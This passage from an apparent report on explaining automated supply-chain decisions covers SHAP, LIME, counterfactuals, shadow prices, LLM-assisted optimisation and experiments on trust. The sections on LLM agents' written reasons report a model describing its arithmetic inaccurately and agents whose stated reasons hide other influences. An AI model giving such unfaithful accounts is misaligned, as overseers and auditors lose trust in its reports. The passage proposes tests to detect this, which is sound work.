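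Those who want to keep human approval can point to the buyers and students in the earlier experiments, who knew or noticed things that the software missed. They can also argue that planners who stop placing orders lose their skill and may be little help when the agent fails. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) likewise argues that automation can leave software engineers with the rare, difficult cases but without the routine practice they need to handle them.

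But approving 200 proposals a day does little to prepare a planner for that emergency, since the planner mostly confirms numbers the agent has already worked out. The company could instead have each planner order a small, rotating set of products without the agent. This would maintain the planners' skill and let the company keep comparing their orders with the agent's. Requiring approval is much easier to justify for decisions that are few, costly and hard to undo. A planner with three supplier contracts to consider in a month can spend a day on each.

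## Producing an explanation of an automated decision

Different people need different explanations of an automated decision. A planner deciding whether to accept or change an escalated order for 184 units needs to know which inputs drove the order, in time to check the doubtful ones before the ordering deadline. A supplier that has just lost business wants a reason it can act on, such as its price or delivery time. An auditor may need to reconstruct the whole decision a year later.

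| Who asks | Typical question | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Why 184 units this week and not 79? | Which inputs changed, and how much each contributed |
| Supplier | Why did we lose the order? | What change in the offer would have won it |
| Auditor | Does this order follow from the data and rules of that day? | The inputs, settings and calculation, complete enough to repeat |

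### What would have changed the order

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The shop's order of 79 units rests on a lead time of two weeks. With a lead time of one week, the order would have to cover two weeks of demand instead of three, and the target would be:

200 + 0.8416 × 20 × √2 = 224

The shop already has 250 units on hand or on order, so it would order nothing. A planner who knows that this supplier now delivers within a week can see that the order is wrong without understanding the safety factor.

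Other changes would also have cancelled the order. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Actual value | Value that cancels the order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Average weekly demand | 100 | 73 |
| Stock on hand or on order | 250 | 329 |
| Margin | 4 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | None |

Changing the standard deviation of demand can't cancel the order, because the shop needs 300 units even if demand is perfectly steady. Software that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change, but weeks, units and dollars have no common scale, so somebody has to decide what "smallest" means. For a planner, the best change is one that could plausibly be true and is easy to check. The supplier can confirm a lead time by phone, and staff can count the stock. A margin of 0.08 would also cancel the order, but knowing that isn't useful.

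### Dividing a change among its causes

Suppose average demand last quarter was 90 units a week and the lead time was one week, so the target had to cover two weeks. The target was 203.80 units last quarter and is 329.15 now. To see how much of the rise comes from demand and how much from the longer cover period, a planner can calculate the target for all four combinations of old and new demand with old and new cover periods.

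| | 2 weeks of cover | 3 weeks of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 90 | 203.80 | 299.15 |
| Demand of 100 | 223.80 | 329.15 |

If demand changes first, it adds 20 units and the longer cover then adds 105.35. If cover changes first, it adds 95.35 and demand then adds 30. The two answers differ because the ten extra customers in the extra week result from both changes together.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could change. Demand's share is (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 units, and cover's share is (95.35 + 105.35) / 2 = 100.35 units. The two add up to the full rise of 125.35. The longer cover accounts for four-fifths of the rise, so the planner should check the lead time first and then the sales forecast.

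The contributions depend on which number the software explains and which period it uses as the starting point. With 250 units already on hand or on order, the four combinations lead to orders of 0, 0, 49.15 and 79.15 units. Demand then accounts for 15 units of the order and cover for 64.15. If the starting point were a quarter in which cover was already three weeks, demand would account for the whole 30-unit rise in the target. A screen that shows a planner these contributions should therefore also show which quantity they add up to and which period they start from.

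### SHAP and LIME for a forecasting model

A common way to explain a forecasting model is to score how much each input contributed to a single forecast. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls this approach "extremely popular".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which extends the shop's calculation to any number of inputs. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

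*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the model's forecast using only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this share is always one half, as in the shop example.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill the gaps. For a demand forecast, a common version works like this:

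1. Collect a background set of past weeks and average the model's forecasts for them. This average is the base value, which is the best guess for a week about which nothing is known.
2. Fix some inputs at this week's values, for example the price and last week's sales. Fill in the rest from each background week in turn, run the model every time and average the forecasts.
3. Fix one more input, such as the promotion, and repeat. The change in the average is that input's effect in this combination.
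4. Repeat for the other combinations and average the effects with the weights in the formula. The base value plus all the contributions equals the forecast.

Suppose a simple model's forecast is 35, plus half of last week's sales, plus 20 if there is a promotion. In the background weeks, sales averaged 80 and one week in five had a promotion, so the base value is 35 + 40 + 4 = 79. Last week's sales were 90 and this week has a promotion, so the forecast is 35 + 45 + 20 = 100. Last week's sales contribute 0.5 × (90 − 80) = 5 and the promotion contributes 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16, which together account for the difference of 21 between the forecast and the base value.

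Filling in values from other weeks treats the inputs as independent. If a promotion always comes with a lower price, the procedure will also run the model on promotions at full price, a situation absent from its training data. Another difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with each input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to more than a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee therefore also proposed Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of combinations and uses a weighted regression to estimate all the contributions at once.

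LIME works differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to describe how a model behaves close to one particular case:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of this week's inputs, each with a random selection switched off, for example with the promotion removed.
2. Run the forecasting model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original week.
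4. Choose a small number of inputs and fit a weighted linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's output is short, and the method needs no access to the model's inner workings. But if the forecast jumps when the price drops below a threshold, a straight line may not fit well, even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the simple model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies are another source of error, so the explanation may differ from one run to the next.

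Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's original weights, chosen by rule of thumb, can produce contributions that do not add up to the forecast. They proved that only the Shapley division meets all three of these conditions: the contributions add up, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input's effect larger in every combination of the other inputs. This is a good argument for dividing a forecast the way SHAP does, but a company still has to choose which past weeks to use as the background.

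Scores like these can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues examined software that sorted messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost only in the atheism group. A demand model could rely on a product code in the same way and fail when the codes change.

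SHAP and LIME explain the forecast, but the planner has to approve an order. The shop's formula applies the weekly forecast to three weeks, so the promotion's 16 units a week account for 48 of the 79 units. A planner who knows that the promotion lasts only one week would see the mistake at once. The model adds 20 units a week for a promotion, so the two extra weeks make the order 40 units too large. The SHAP contribution for those two weeks is only 32 units because SHAP compares this week with an average week, which already includes a one-in-five chance of a promotion.

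### Explaining an optimised plan

An optimiser's plan is harder to explain because each decision depends on the others. In this example, two warehouses supply two shops, and the table shows the freight cost per unit.

| | Stock | To shop 1, which needs 80 | To shop 2, which needs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 100 | $2 | $3 |
| Warehouse B | 200 | $4 | $8 |

The cheapest plan costs $780. A sends all its stock to shop 2, while B sends 80 units to shop 1 and 20 to shop 2. The manager of shop 1 may well ask why the shop's goods come from B at $4 a unit when A could deliver them for $2.

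The explanation starts with the binding constraints, which are the limits the plan has reached. A has no stock left, whereas B still has 100 units. Each unit from A saves $2 if it goes to shop 1 and $5 if it goes to shop 2, so shop 2 gets all of A's units.

The shadow price of a constraint is the amount by which the total cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. One more unit at A would replace a delivery from B to shop 2 and save $5, so the shadow price of A's stock is $5. For B it is zero, because B already has more than it needs. Shadow prices hold only within a range. After 20 extra units, A would supply all of shop 2, and each further unit would save $2 at shop 1. A hundred extra units would therefore save $260, rather than the $500 that the $5 shadow price would suggest.

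The manager may find it more convincing to see the alternative. An analyst can add a rule that A must supply shop 1 and solve the problem again. The new plan costs $1,020, so the manager's preference would cost the company an extra $240.

Re-solving finds the result of a changed rule, while a counterfactual looks for a change in the inputs that would produce a result somebody wants. For example, no discount on the route from A to shop 1 would make A supply that shop, because even free delivery would save only $4 a unit. But A would supply it if freight from B to shop 2 fell from $8 to less than $5.

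In *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) developed such explanations for people affected by a plan. In one of their examples, the United Nations' World Food Programme uses an optimiser to choose the cheapest basket of foods that meets people's nutritional needs. A supplier whose product is not in the basket will want to know how far it would have to cut the price, or change the product's nutrients, to be included. The explanation also gives the supplier a starting point for negotiation.

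Ties complicate the answer. If freight from B to shop 2 costs exactly $5, two plans are equally cheap, and the optimiser may still return the one that leaves shop 1 with B. Kurtz and colleagues call a change a weak counterfactual if at least one of the best plans then has the desired feature, and a strong counterfactual if all of them do. Both appear too hard to compute for large problems. A relative counterfactual, which requires only that some plan with the feature stays within a set cost, takes about as long to find as the original plan. A supplier that lost a tie may have needed no change at all, and the company will then have to explain its choice by something other than cost.

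A company should also consider whether an explanation reveals confidential information. Telling a supplier that a price 3% lower would have won may reveal a competitor's bid. The company could instead say that the price was too high and the delivery time was acceptable, which is less precise but still useful.

Real plans often involve whole trucks and minimum order quantities, so an ordinary shadow price can mislead. One more unit may fit on a half-empty truck at no extra cost, while the next unit needs another truck. Re-solving the plan still works. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends counterfactuals to plans like these, but notes that researchers have only begun to explore this approach.

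### Asking an optimiser questions in plain language

Most planners cannot add a rule to an optimisation model themselves. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Microsoft uses to plan the delivery of servers to its data centres. A planner types a question, such as how much more it would cost to deliver certain equipment a week earlier. An LLM turns the question into a small change to the mathematical model, the optimiser solves the changed model, and the LLM puts the result into words. The new plan is only for comparison, so a question cannot accidentally change the real one.

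The explanation comes from a fresh calculation, so it is more reliable than asking the LLM to guess why the optimiser made a choice. However, if the LLM misreads the planner's question, the optimiser correctly answers a question the planner did not ask. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4, and they give the example of a user who asks whether the company can use a factory "better", which might mean at lower cost, with higher output or more evenly over time. The screen should therefore show the exact change next to the result, for example "warehouse A must supply all 80 units for shop 1".

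Microsoft estimates that the system saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating these delivery plans, and that answers arrive in minutes instead of days. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, and the chapter doesn't describe a comparison group. The system supports only the most common types of question.

In *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization*, Venkatachalam (2025) gives the LLM a larger part in the explanation. The optimiser in this case study moves stock between a retailer's distribution centres to prevent shortages, and LLMs summarise the results for analysts, managers and executives. To test the system, Venkatachalam simulated five centres and deliberately created shortages at one. The optimiser moved 294 units over six weeks, for a claimed saving of $394,734.

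That saving is about $1,340 for each unit moved. It is measured against moving nothing and incurring simulated penalties for the shortages, so it depends heavily on the size of those penalties. The study reports a projected shortfall of 1,141 units by the last week but does not explain how moving 294 units removed it.

Venkatachalam evaluated the stock transfers but reproduced the LLM's summaries of them without reporting any check of their accuracy or any test with planners. The LLM's instructions were to describe how the transfers resolved the shortages and to report savings only where costs had fallen, so a summary could leave out a week in which the transfers made things worse. A company that uses a prompt template like this should also ask for remaining shortages and cost increases, and have ordinary software fill in the figures.

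### Using rules that people can read

Another option is to make the decision with a readable rule instead of an opaque model. The rule itself is then the explanation, so nobody has to produce an approximate one.

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) used software to search for such rules in the form of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The software created many random trees, tried them in a simulated supply chain, and combined and altered the better ones to make the next generation. Within each tree, a learning procedure worked out which action earned the most at each endpoint.

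The researchers tested the trees on two problems. In one, a fictional company decided which of 100 customer orders to make itself and which to outsource. It earned 100 for an order on time and 50 for a late one, and paid 30 to outsource. Under the best tree for one set of orders, the company outsourced any order that needed more than four units of component A. The other problem was to schedule the production of laser-cutting machines so that the last one was finished as early as possible. It included 345 real orders from a manufacturer whose group employs one of the researchers.

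Each method except the due-date rule had 5,000 simulation runs in each of ten attempts. The table gives the averages for one set of outsourcing orders, one artificial schedule and the manufacturer's real orders.

| Method | Outsourcing revenue (higher is better) | Artificial schedule length (lower is better) | Real schedule length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 7,313 | 452.6 | 2,055 |
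| Optuna, a general-purpose optimiser | 7,868 | 450.9 | 1,918 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | 7,691 | 451.7 | 1,873 |
| Trees from the researchers' method | 7,666 | 454.8 | 1,737 |
| Trees from an older evolutionary method | 7,650 | 451.7 | 1,565 |
| Earliest due date first | not tested | 462.0 | 1,510 |

Genetti and colleagues conclude that readable trees can match and sometimes beat opaque methods. In the outsourcing problem, their trees earned 1% to 3% less than the best method across three sets of orders, which a company might accept in return for a rule it can read. In the scheduling problem, their trees did slightly worse than random search on three of the four artificial schedules. On the real orders, they did better than the opaque methods but took 15% longer than the rule "earliest due date first", which anyone can apply without software.

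The researchers suggest that the opaque methods might match the due-date rule with more simulation runs. Even so, a company should try the simplest readable rules before it pays for a complex method, even one that can be explained. But readable models do not always do as well. Genetti and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baryannis and colleagues in which decision trees predicted late deliveries less accurately than an opaque model.

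A readable rule can also fail to show why it is better than the alternatives, which is the most important question. The outsourcing tree shows that the limit is four units of component A, but not why four is better than six. To find out, someone has to run the simulation again with other limits.

### Letting a solver calculate the order

An LLM can handle emails and conversations that a formula cannot, but a formula's arithmetic is easier to show. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) combines the two for small businesses without analysts. The LLM interviews the manager until it has filled in a table of twelve items with no gaps or contradictions. The items include the lead time, the holding cost and whether customers wait for out-of-stock goods. In one conversation, the manager first described unserved customers as lost sales but later wanted some of them to wait, so the LLM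 pointed out the conflict and asked the manager to decide.

A solver, software that calculates the best policy from the table, then searches for the best reorder point and order-up-to level, which together form a simple rule. It also trains a neural network that can handle more complicated situations. The system saves the table, the conversation and the results as files so that someone can repeat the calculation later. If the solver chose the simple rule, a person can do this on paper. If it chose the neural network, a person can rerun it but cannot follow how it reaches a decision. In that case, the system also offers the simple rule and states how much more it would cost, which was 20.5% in one example.

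Across 70 simulated businesses, this system's costs were 32.1% lower on average than those of GPT-4o, which interviewed the manager and set the policy by itself. GPT-4o did no better when the researchers gave it the exact figures, which suggests that its main weakness was calculation. In one case it advised the manager to reorder when stock fell to 89 units and to restock to 80, the most the business could store.

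These results probably overstate the advantage over a current LLM agent, because GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and had no solver to call. Another LLM, trained on the answers of 66 people, played the manager, and Duan and colleagues measured only costs, so the test does not show whether real managers would understand the system's explanations.

In InventoryBench, a similar division of work scored lower overall than letting the LLM make the final decision, mainly because of the lost shipments. A company can keep some of the LLM's advantage by letting it correct a named input to the formula instead of the order. For example, the LLM could propose a lower figure for the stock in transit and list the overdue shipments as its reason. A planner could then check each shipment with the carrier, and the formula would calculate the order from the corrected figure.

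### What an LLM agent's written reasons are

An LLM agent that sets the order itself can also write a paragraph explaining why. The model has no log of the calculations behind the order, so this paragraph is newly generated text rather than a record of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. A company should therefore test an agent with the same explanation request it will use in practice.

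*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorised pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a calculation. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the model had not used that method.

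An agent's written reasoning can influence an order only if the agent writes it before giving the order, because the agent then reads that reasoning when it produces the order quantity. Even then, the reasoning may leave out something important.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that people who ask "why?" usually want a justification, not a description of the mechanism. People cannot observe their own brains either, and we still accept their reasons. This is a fair point for the planner's purposes. If an agent orders 184 units and cites a supplier's email about a three-week delay, the planner can read the email and judge whether the delay justifies the order, so what happened inside the model matters less.

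But the objection does not help an auditor who suspects that the agent favours one supplier, because the auditor needs to know what caused the choice. The agent could give a good justification for every order and still choose that supplier for another reason, such as the position of its name in a list. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, but argue against treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging finding, that a model's explanations help people or software predict what it will do.

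A company can also explain an LLM agent's order without relying on the agent's stated reasons, by changing an input and rerunning the agent. One comparison is not enough, because the orders vary from run to run. The shop could run its agent 30 times with a lead time of two weeks and 30 times with one week, then compare the average orders. If the agent always cites the lead time but the averages are almost the same, the order depends mainly on something else.

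## Checking whether an explanation is true and useful

A company has to test whether an explanation of an order is faithful and stable. A faithful explanation names what drove the order, and a stable one stays the same when someone retrains the model or repeats the analysis. An accurate explanation can still fail to help the planner, so the company also has to test how explanations affect the people who read them.

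None of these tests shows whether the decision was right. If someone types a lead time of 20 weeks instead of 2, "the lead time is 20 weeks" is a faithful and stable explanation of the order for 1,927 units. It is also useful, because a planner who reads it will probably spot the error.

### Deleting the inputs an explanation names

A common test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's predictions change. If the model relies on those inputs, removing them should change its predictions far more than removing randomly chosen ones.

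Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this test on 5,964 international shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health goods from a US aid programme. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment went by air rather than by truck or ship. One was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Three were neural networks of different sizes, and two were tree ensembles, which combine the answers of many decision trees. The 47 inputs were the shipment's quantity, value, unit price and weight, plus a yes-or-no entry for each of 38 countries and five product groups. They left out freight cost because it nearly reveals how the shipment travelled.

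A program that always predicts "air" is right 75.8% of the time, because that share of the shipments went by air. The trained models' average accuracy over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets ranged from 83.3% for the smallest neural network to 86.8% for one of the tree ensembles.

The researchers removed an input by replacing it with its average. They did this for 20 of the 100 divisions because SHAP requires running each model many times.

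| How the five removed inputs were chosen | Average change in the predicted probability of air | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Ranked highest by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| At random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Replacing a yes-or-no input with its average creates unrealistic data, such as a shipment that is about one-eighth bound for Nigeria, so the researchers repeated the test with values drawn from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random choice. This version can still produce a shipment bound for two countries at once, but the gap between the two methods and random choice is too wide for that to explain it.

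Beating a random choice is weak evidence that a ranking is right, however. Most of the 47 inputs barely affect the predictions, so five random ones will usually miss those that matter, and a ranking could beat them even if some of its top five were wrong. The test also used one ranking for each trained model, so it supports statements such as "this model relies heavily on weight" but does not check the explanation of a single shipment, which is what a planner usually sees. To check that, a company has to replace the inputs named for one order and recalculate the order.

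### Why good models can tell different stories

Balfaqih and Arief measured stability by comparing lists of the five most important inputs. The overlap between two lists is the number of inputs on both, divided by the number on either. Two lists that share three inputs have seven distinct inputs between them, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

After retraining on a different split of the data, the tree ensembles kept most of their leading inputs, with average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. The smallest neural network averaged only 0.38. A planner who saw that network's explanation in March and again after an April update could find half the listed inputs replaced, even though nothing about the freight had changed.

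The six models' lists also differed from each other. The models' average accuracies were within four percentage points, but the average overlap between two models' lists was 0.44, or about three shared inputs out of five. One pair shared a single input, and another had identical lists. A company that asked a vendor for the correlation between the full rankings would miss these differences. That correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, because the models ranked the many inputs that hardly matter in a similar order.

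Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied mostly on destination and product type. The largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. A logistics manager who saw only the explanation from logistic regression might look for better routes to particular countries, while one who saw the tree ensembles' explanation might change shipment sizes.

Both explanations can be faithful because two inputs often carry the same information. Suppose the shop has run a promotion in one week out of five, always cutting the price from $5 to $4. It has sold 100 units in each normal week and 120 in each promotion week. One model forecasts 100 units plus 20 for a promotion. Another uses only the price and forecasts 200 − 20 × price.

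| Week | Model that uses the promotion | Model that uses the price |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion, price $5 | 100 | 100 |
| Promotion, price $4 | 120 | 120 |
| Promotion, price $5 | 120 | 100 |
| No promotion, price $4 | 100 | 120 |

The two models are equally accurate on all past weeks. In a promotion week, SHAP attributes 16 of the units to the promotion in one model and to the price in the other. Both explanations pass the deletion test, since changing the price affects only the model that uses it. But the planner can't tell from either explanation whether customers respond to the price or to the display at the front of the shop. The models make different predictions for a promotion at full price and for a price of $4 without a promotion, so the shop can find out by trying either.

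Balfaqih and Arief recommend acting on inputs that lead in every good model, such as quantity and the Nigeria entry in their data, and treating an input that leads in only one model as a hypothesis to check. This is sensible, but models that agree could still share the same mistake, because they all learned from the same records. Those records also show what staff chose rather than what would have worked best. If staff flew goods to Nigeria out of habit, every model would learn that habit and every explanation would accurately reflect it.

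Shipments to Zambia, Zimbabwe and their neighbours tended to go by truck or ship, and those to Nigeria and Vietnam by air. Access to the coast did not explain this pattern. Balfaqih and Arief suggest that good roads from the ports of southern and eastern Africa, along with congestion and security problems in Nigeria, might explain it, but they note that SHAP values cannot establish that these were the causes.

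Two methods can also appear to disagree about a single decision when both are right. For one shipment of test kits to Nigeria, SHAP gave the quantity a positive contribution in most models, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. SHAP compares the shipment with an average one, whereas LIME estimates the effect of a small increase. In the shop's price model, a price of $4 adds 16 units compared with an average week, but each extra dollar would remove 20. A screen that shows "+16" or "−20" next to the word "price" needs to state whether the number is a comparison with an average week or the effect of adding a dollar.

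### Explanations combined from several suppliers' models

A company may buy its demand forecast from one vendor and its delivery-risk score from another, then feed both into its own ordering software. The company can explain its own software, but it often has to rely on the vendors to explain theirs.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when companies combine such explanations. The title refers to organisations that supply models and data to each other, and the running example is a hiring tool, but the arithmetic is the same for replenishment. Each explanation estimates how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. To find the effect across two models, the company multiplies the two estimates.

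Suppose a vendor reports that each extra unit sold last week raises the weekly forecast by 0.5 units. The shop's formula covers three weeks, so the order rises by 1.5 units. If the true figure is 0.4, the correct effect on the order is 1.2, and an error of 0.1 in the vendor's explanation becomes an error of 0.3 in the shop's. The formula is exact, but another opaque model in its place would add its own estimation error.

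Hopkins and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the error can grow exponentially with the number of models in a chain. A model that halves its input also halves any error in it, so some chains will accumulate much less error.

The researchers also simulated networks of small neural networks and compared two explanations of the same output, one from running LIME on the whole system and one from combining separate LIME explanations of each model. The two explanations diverged further as the networks gained more levels or more models at each level. Someone using the combined explanation to reverse a decision also had to make larger changes than someone using the whole-system explanation. A supplier that lost an order, for example, could end up cutting its price sharply when delivering slightly sooner would have been enough.

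The simulation may exaggerate the problem for vendors that produce their explanations carefully. It used only 50 or 100 altered copies of the inputs for each explanation, although Hopkins and colleagues write that LIME typically takes hundreds or thousands of runs. More runs would reduce the random error in every link of the chain.

A company can avoid combining explanations by changing an initial input and rerunning the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues assume that most customers will not do this routinely, because thousands of extra calls to a vendor's model for every decision would be expensive. The cost is modest for a single disputed decision. At one cent per call, 1,000 runs cost $10, less than the $15 review in the earlier example.

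### Testing an LLM agent's written reasons

The evidence on LLMs' own explanations is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, as Barez and colleagues describe, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations help to predict what they will do. Both can be true. A reason can be a good guide to how an agent will behave in similar cases without describing the calculation inside it. For most purposes in a supply chain, a company needs only the guide to behaviour, and it can check that by rerunning its own agent with changed inputs, as in the earlier lead-time example:

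1. Choose past decisions for which the agent gave a specific reason.
2. Change that reason in the input, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run both versions many times and compare the decisions.
4. Do the same with details that the agent did not mention and that should not matter.

Suppose the shop's agent orders about 184 units and cites a supplier's email announcing a three-week lead time. In the changed version, the email confirms the usual two weeks, so the right order falls by 105 units. If the agent's orders have a standard deviation of 20 from run to run, the difference between the average orders over 30 runs of each version has a standard error of 20 × √(2/30), or about 5 units, so a fall of around 105 would be unmistakable.

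| | Changing the input changes the decision | Changing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cites the input | The reason is probably faithful | The reason did not drive the decision |
| The agent does not cite it | The agent has left out an influence | No sign of a problem |

Influences that the agent leaves out of its explanations are harder to find. Suppose two suppliers offer identical terms and the agent always explains its choice by reliability. The tester runs the comparison 100 times with each supplier listed first. If the agent picks the same supplier 70 times when its name comes first and 40 times when it comes second, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. The order clearly affects the choice, though the agent never mentions it. Nobody can test every detail this way, so it makes sense to start with those that would be unfair or expensive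 if they mattered, such as a supplier's name, its place in a list, or how confidently its email is written.

The test can also mislead. If both the email and the supplier file give a lead time of three weeks, changing only the email may leave the order at 184, and a true reason will look false. The agent may also react to the contradiction between the two sources instead of to the shorter lead time. The tester therefore has to change the fact everywhere it appears. It also helps to read the agent's new explanation, because if it still cites a delay that the tester has removed, the agent is not using the evidence it cites.

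### Whether it helps to see how a model works

A true explanation can still lead people to worse decisions. The best-known evidence from a supply chain comes from Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared the allocators' decisions when they had advice from one of two algorithms.

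*Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article by Brown from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how allocators responded to advice from two algorithms. For half the decisions, the advice came from an easy-to-follow weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often. When the two algorithms performed about equally well, the allocators' overrides of the simple one led to more stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue.

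To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators came up with a story about how it had reached the number and what it had missed. They then overruled it because they overestimated their own understanding of the situation, which the researchers call overconfident troubleshooting. Allocators couldn't troubleshoot the opaque model this way because they couldn't see how it worked. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure.

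That second influence makes the experiment hard to interpret. The two algorithms differed in how easy they were to understand, what data they used, and who had helped to build them, so the experiment does not show what would happen if Tapestry hid the workings of the simple algorithm or added an explanation to the complex one. A company could also copy the influence of colleagues without using an opaque model, by having experienced planners test a readable one.

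*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 609 people managed a bread shop and chose how many loaves to order each day. The algorithm stayed the same, and only what people learned about it varied. In each of 30 rounds, most of them entered an order, saw the software's recommendation, and then kept their own number or switched. Daily demand ranged either from 450 to 550 loaves or from 50 to 950.

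| What people saw besides the recommendation | Followed it overall | With steady demand | With variable demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why the software is designed as it is | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates each order, step by step | 39.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both the why and the how | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Its running profit next to their own | 48.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

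Showing people how the software worked made them less likely to follow it. After adjusting for demand and people's initial trust in AI, the drop was about 7 percentage points for the step-by-step explanation, which could be chance, and 9 points for the combined one, which is less likely to be chance. The researchers suggest that people who had seen the calculation thought they could do it better themselves. But only 52 of the 609 earned more than the software, and people would have earned about 10% more on average by following it every time.

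The software in this experiment nearly always made better decisions than the person, so anything that made people ignore it lost them money. But a planner is mainly useful for catching the occasional order that is badly wrong, and the experiment included none. If it had, an explanation that makes people more sceptical might have saved more money than it lost.

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, found a different effect of transparency. About 230 online workers reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for Walmart food products and could change them. One version of the screen showed only the forecast. A second split the forecast into the general level of sales and the effects of the season, the day of the week and special events, and a third also let people change each part.

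| Version of the screen | Forecasts people changed | Final error, where the software alone is 1 | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Parts shown | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Parts shown and adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

People who saw the parts made smaller changes overall, but the differences in final error could easily be due to chance. In all three groups, people made the forecasts slightly worse on average. Those with the adjustable version left more forecasts alone, but some made very large changes, because redrawing the general level of sales can move all 14 days at once. This qualifies the earlier advice to let people adjust inputs. The merchants who raised profits by adjusting inputs knew something about their products, whereas Feddersen's participants had no such knowledge to add, and a bonus encouraged them to try to improve the forecasts.

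The groups may also have differed from the start. Feddersen acknowledges that the simplest version took less time for the same basic pay, so more experienced workers may have picked it. These workers may have cared more about the bonus and so changed more forecasts.

Both experiments give reason not to judge an explanation by asking people what they think of it. Feddersen's participants were happiest with the screen that explained nothing, and those with the most detailed screen reported understanding the model least. In the bread shop experiment, people trusted the software less when demand was variable, yet followed it more often.

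### Showing how well the software has done

Knowing how often the software is right may help a planner more than knowing how it works. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments in which inventory managers saw information about their ordering system's performance. Both positive and negative information improved their orders, but negative information helped more. The improvement was greatest among managers who had been performing poorly and those with slow-selling or unpredictable products.

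The paper attributes the improvement partly to managers following the system more and partly to their thinking harder about their own orders. Telling managers about the system's weaknesses probably helped by showing them which decisions needed their attention, although it might have been expected to make them follow the system less. A planner who knows that the software does badly on new products can spend time on those and leave the rest alone.

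In the bread shop, people who saw the software's running profit trusted it more than those with only general information, but it was not clear that they followed it more often. This comparison is weaker than the others because Altintas and colleagues recruited the running-profit group four months after the other groups. People also can't tell from a single running total which recommendations to doubt. A more useful display for a planner would show the software's record on similar products, such as "for new products, stock ran out in 30% of weeks".

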